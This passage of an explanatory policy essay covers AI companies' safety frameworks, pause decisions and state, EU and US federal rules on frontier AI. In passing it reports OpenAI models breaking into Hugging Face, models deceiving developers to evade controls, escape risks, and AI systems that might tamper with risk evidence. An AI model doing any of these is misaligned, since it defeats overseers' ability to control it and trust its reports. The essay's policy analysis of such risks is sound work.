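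One reader asked Soares whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within the next year would change the prediction. The restrictions took longer. The United States suspended funding for the most dangerous experiments in May 2025 and banned such funding in July 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began. The ban applies only to US federal money, so it falls well short of the global agreement Soares had in mind, but it is more than the "approximately nothing" he saw in 2022.

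## What evidence do AI companies and laws require before acting?

The largest AI companies have written down in advance which findings would make them act, and several governments have made part of this practice law. The companies' documents, called safety frameworks, list capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. The three best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

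| Framework | Finding that triggers action | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model crosses a capability threshold, such as helping people with basic training make biological weapons | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Planned safeguards, explained in a public risk report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Safeguards before release and, at Critical, during development |
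| Google, September 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level", with earlier tests as a warning | Internal safety councils | A reviewed argument that release is safe |

The three companies base their decisions on what a model can do, which they can test, so they do not have to wait for a disaster or estimate its probability. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for capabilities that could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", so its framework was designed for hazards that have never occurred.

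The frameworks are much vaguer about how sure a company has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify what level of assurance its safeguards must reach, and so commits itself to little.

### When a company cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, were meant to stop people using the model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to protect it from theft by sophisticated criminals. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. But its policy required them because the company had also not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold at which they became necessary.

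A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, so doubt about whether a model is dangerous becomes a reason for safeguards. For comparison, suppose a bridge can carry 10 tonnes, and a lorry weighs 9 tonnes on a scale that may be wrong by 2. The lorry can cross if the bridge's owner has to show that it is too heavy, but not if the driver has to show that it is light enough. The standard also gives the developer a reason to measure a model's risks more accurately.

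Acting on weak evidence means that some harmless models will carry safeguards they don't need. For Opus 4 that burden was fairly small, because people could still use the model and Anthropic can exempt trusted users from some of the filters. Acting on the same evidence would have been harder to justify if the policy had required the company to withdraw the model.

Anthropic also set its own rules and decided for itself that Opus 4 was safely below the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that it had published no such definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. In March 2025, the company publicly recorded in its changelog that it would no longer define the tests for each new level in advance, but this was only about two months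 before the old promise would have applied.

A rule of this kind also becomes harder to follow as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work. If tests can no longer show that new models are below the threshold, a company must either treat every new model as dangerous or accept weaker evidence of safety.

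OpenAI likewise said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, after a few days of tests, it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

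After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use. So OpenAI partially paused when it suspected that the model met the threshold, then released it almost immediately after confirming that it did. This is consistent with the framework, since the threshold triggers safeguards and not a ban. But it means that the important judgement was whether the safeguards were good enough, which is harder to test than whether a model can break into a computer.

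Astra was one reason for caution that summer. Another was that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July, a near-miss for loss of control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused one stage of training its newest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

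One of OpenAI's new rules applies the "cannot rule out" standard to security alarms. If the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In September the company went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It admitted that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

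### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, when it completely rewrote the policy.

Anthropic said that the risk to the world depends on every developer. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It therefore divided its framework into plans it will follow regardless of its competitors and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

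The company admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It thus accepted a plausible mechanism as sufficient evidence for loosening a safeguard. A pause by one company may indeed achieve little.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must match their precautions before proceeding. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. If so, it is free to continue, although it says it may pause anyway. Its old promise required it to stop if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate.

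A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the speed, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and says it has been hard to apply.

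The policy replaces the promise with a risk report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must say whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk (in effect, the argument that other companies' models are already just as dangerous), the board and an independent trust must approve it too. That is a sensible precaution, because every company in a race could use the same argument at once.

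### A delay that no incident prompted

Nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident had prompted the delay; Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time.

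OpenAI's summer pause followed a break-in and a worrying test result. Anthropic delayed because it lacked assurance, a lower evidence standard for stopping than any of its published thresholds. But nobody outside the company could have required the delay, and Anthropic will decide when the higher standard has been met. The influenza researchers who paused their own work in 2012 had the same freedom.

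Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The two views are compatible because a company can lose six weeks on one AI model while its research, and everyone else's, continues.

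The delay was meant to make the next model safer, but the forecasters' figure doesn't measure how much safer it will be. The figure does show that spending six weeks on security doesn't give the world six more weeks to prepare.

Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. In the group's model, continuing this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same model, so their result is not independent support. All these figures are forecasts of events that have never happened, so they deserve the same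 caution as forecasts of a catastrophe.

### California, New York and Illinois

Company frameworks became a starting point for legislation. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for their most advanced models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

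The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A risk can be foreseeable before the harm has ever happened, so the law accepts evidence of how the harm could happen.

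Anthropic uses the same words for larger harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses the legal definition in separate documents. An AI-enabled attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California law but perhaps not under Anthropic's policy.

SB 53 sets no probability of catastrophe at which a developer must stop. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards in its own framework, and the state can penalise it for not keeping to them. The developer can also change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this can therefore enforce a promise to pause only until the developer removes it from its framework.

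California's law is weak on near-misses. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but most kinds of incident count only if somebody has already been hurt. If thieves copy a model and nobody is injured, the developer need not report it. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be reportable only if it involved that kind of deception or caused enough harm. California will therefore miss many of the AI equivalents of the harmless failures that nuclear regulators learn from. It will receive some other evidence, because large developers must regularly send the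 state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would also have required them to report some events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk, including near-misses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it close to California's law, and the ban on release was dropped.

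The final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline will help officials respond to an incident, but it doesn't make them more likely to hear about events outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

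Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two laws, but it does more to establish who checks the evidence. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors can fairly easily check whether a company did what it promised. It is harder to judge whether the promise was adequate, and auditors may disagree about that as much as the experts on laboratory risk did.

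### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which it ties to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the European market because of a model's reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

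A developer can contest this by giving "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model poses no systemic risk. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as Anthropic did under the "cannot rule out" standard, but here a public authority judges the arguments. Until the authority accepts them, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

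A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. As in California, the companies write the standard, but the code requires them to define what level of each risk they would accept before they see the results. They go ahead only if the model stays within those levels, and they must usually bring in outside evaluators as well.

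The code gives companies two days to report a model's involvement in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. The theft of a model counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt, so the code covers one kind of near-miss that California's law leaves out. Companies don't have to report other near-misses separately, but they are meant to include data on them when it helps explain a serious incident.

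If the European Commission's own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can also ask the developer for further safeguards, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Officials need more than a failure to rule out danger, but much less than proof that a disaster is likely. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

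### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but could advance after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may be unreceptive.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear.

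Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the developer would carry the burden of proof. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let officials block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have fewer standards to judge it by. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would see evidence that no outside test could provide, including evidence about models the public can't yet use.

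Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing AI risk is not good enough. He would still rather have the government make those judgements than leave companies to weigh the risks of their own products. Both points seem right. People would argue over "unacceptable risk" much as they have over "substantial risk" in the rules on virus research.

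Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Regulators could enforce such a cap without proving anything about a particular model, just as police can enforce a speed limit without proving that a driver was about to crash. The cap would also slow harmless research, so Congress would need good evidence that AI research in general had become dangerous. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this idea, since it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

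Most of that proposal's measures would take 18 months to start. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A slow start matters more when lawmakers have waited for clear evidence, because they have already used up some of the time they had to act.

The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability requires no forecast because courts can judge harm that has already happened. For the same reason, it does little about an unprecedented catastrophe, which could cause more damage than any company could pay for. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that regulation should add to existing liability rather than replace it. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies,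 agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### Developers as judges of their own evidence

Most of these rules depend on findings that the developer produces. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has an interest in concluding that the model is safe to release. Outsiders may not even know who is doing the assessing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

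In their defence, the companies say they know their models best and are adding outside checks. In November 2026 OpenAI let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessments from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

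Outside checks on Anthropic's risk reports are useful but limited. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the independent trust requests a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They can publish their disagreements but can't overrule the company. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

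Anthropic also expects that AI systems may soon do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may be able to deceive the people who read it. Its policy therefore recommends "very high evidentiary standards" at that stage, including carefully checking whether an AI system has tampered with the evidence. An outside auditor who relies on the same AI system would not solve this problem.

### Rules that catch harmless models

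Newsom made the opposite complaint about SB 1047, that its rules would burden models that pose no danger. SB 53 covers a large model used to summarise meetings just as it covers one that can design a virus.

Covering some harmless models matters little when the duties are light, as Casper and colleagues argued about registration. Publishing a framework is a small expense for a company with revenue of $500 million, and smaller developers are exempt from the heaviest requirements. The EU also lets a developer argue for an exemption, and Anthropic suggests that one safety analysis could cover a whole family of similar models. This approach works well for disclosure and testing, but less well for pre-release approval of the kind in the MONITOR Act, which could delay a harmless model for months.

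A small company could also build a dangerous model and avoid the main duties in California and New York because its revenue was below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover that company along with many harmless ones, and a rule based on capability would require someone to test all of their models first.
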